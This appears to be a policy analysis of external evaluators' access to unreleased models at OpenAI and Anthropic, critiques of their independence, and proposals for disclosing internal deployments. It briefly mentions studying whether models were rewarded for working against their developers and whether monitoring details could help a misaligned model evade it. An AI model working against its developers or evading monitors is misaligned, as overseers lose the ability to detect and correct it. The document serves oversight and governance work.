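- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using a sample of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks and monitoring data.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model did so, using selected checkpoints and unreleased models.
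- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about internal-only models.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

METR and Apollo should be able to compare a model with earlier versions of itself to find out when a behaviour appeared during training. But METR's assessment covers a single run, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

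Critics say these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She argues that investigators learn what to ask about from those conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

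OpenAI answers that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Its critics are right about the pledge, since employees are not limited to short projects and approved contacts. It is also unclear whether staff will speak freely. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

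Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another problem. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's team at Anthropic has stronger publication rights than any evaluator at OpenAI is known to have, but it is there because Anthropic invited it.

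### A proposal for regular disclosure

None of these arrangements gives the public a regular account of internal models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose one with four categories:

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on benchmarks relevant to AI research, and the share of internal computing that runs on them |
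| Usage | The tasks they do, how long they work without human steering, and how much of the training code people review |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, attempts to defeat those safeguards, and results of alignment tests |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

The proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. Developers would report every 90 days or whenever they significantly changed how they use these models, whichever came sooner. If a company can't do everything at once, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four items: how far internal models are ahead in important fields, what safeguards apply to them, which behaviours the company watches for, and how much of its training code humans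 review.

This would give outsiders a much better idea of the size of the lead than they have now, but less information about how it arose. The list doesn't include training compute or results from successive checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave that question a lower priority. Without knowing when internal use began, outsiders can't calculate a lead from the delay before release, although a direct comparison of capabilities would be better evidence.

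Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single report for developers to use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. They would require one whenever a developer begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model. This would close the timing gap in quarterly reporting, because even a model used for only six weeks would need a report at the start. They suggest that the report can usually focus on the most capable or riskiest internal model, and that information about insider threats should mostly go to regulators in confidence.

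### The case against fuller disclosure

Developers have reasonable objections to publishing more. Secrecy makes theft harder, and a detailed description of a company's monitoring could help thieves or a misaligned model evade it. Reporting a new pre-training run would warn competitors long before release. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic lists compute and training details among its examples of commercially sensitive information and says that other parts of its safety work could be useful to malicious actors. Disclosure could also speed up a race. If one company revealed that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

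Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by changing what they disclose, when and to whom. A company could immediately tell regulators which base model an internal model comes from, and tell the public after a short delay. It could report the percentage of internal computing used by unreleased models without giving the number of chips. For more sensitive details, such as how its monitors work, it could send encrypted documents to regulators or to evaluators under a non-disclosure agreement.

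Each of these solutions has a drawback. Delaying disclosure protects a company's plans but removes the chance to react in time. At 15 ECI points a year, capability rises about 3.7 points during a 90-day delay, close to the whole gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Aggregate figures hide individual projects, but they would still reveal a large shift towards internal research, which might alarm rivals. Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential. Confidential reports avoid both problems, but their value depends on whether the regulator has the staff to understand them and the power to act.

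The work involved in reporting is a weaker objection. Complicated benchmarks are hard to run reliably, and a company would first have to list its internal models and what they do. But large developers already test their models and write the quarterly summaries for California, so each further report should take much less work. A company that has to publish bad findings might stop looking for them, which is more troubling. Confidential reviews reduce the embarrassment, but a company might still not want the regulator to know.

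Charnock and colleagues concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the models, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since the record can expose a false statement only if someone eventually obtains the facts, and California's complaint alleges that even a state with subpoena power couldn't. The embedded evaluators are a better check, though they can see only what each company allows. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture but published them anyway, which is evidence that a developer can sometimes accept the commercial disadvantage of disclosure.

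### Who can see what

The table shows access as of late November 2026. "Embedded" refers to evaluators working inside Anthropic or OpenAI, who have considerably more access than those testing a model before release.

| Item | Developer | Regulator | Invited evaluator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | EU can request it; not a required item in California's release reports | Depends on the agreement; Anthropic withholds architecture | Rarely; otherwise outside estimates |
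| Base-model lineage | Yes | EU receives a declaration at release | Embedded teams may learn it | EU training summary, sometimes late or missing |
| Number and spacing of tests | Yes | Partly, through policies and summaries | Embedded teams can ask | General policies and scattered details in system cards |
| Results on earlier checkpoints | Yes, where staff ran tests | No routine report | Selected checkpoints for METR and Apollo at OpenAI; usually one or two for others | Occasionally, as with Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview |
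| Start of internal use | Yes | Not necessarily, even with quarterly summaries | METR's team at Anthropic could find out | Occasionally, as with Mythos Preview |
| Unreleased models | Yes | Risk summaries and incident reports, without independent checks | Selected models, with limits on publication | What the developer announces, or what an incident exposes |
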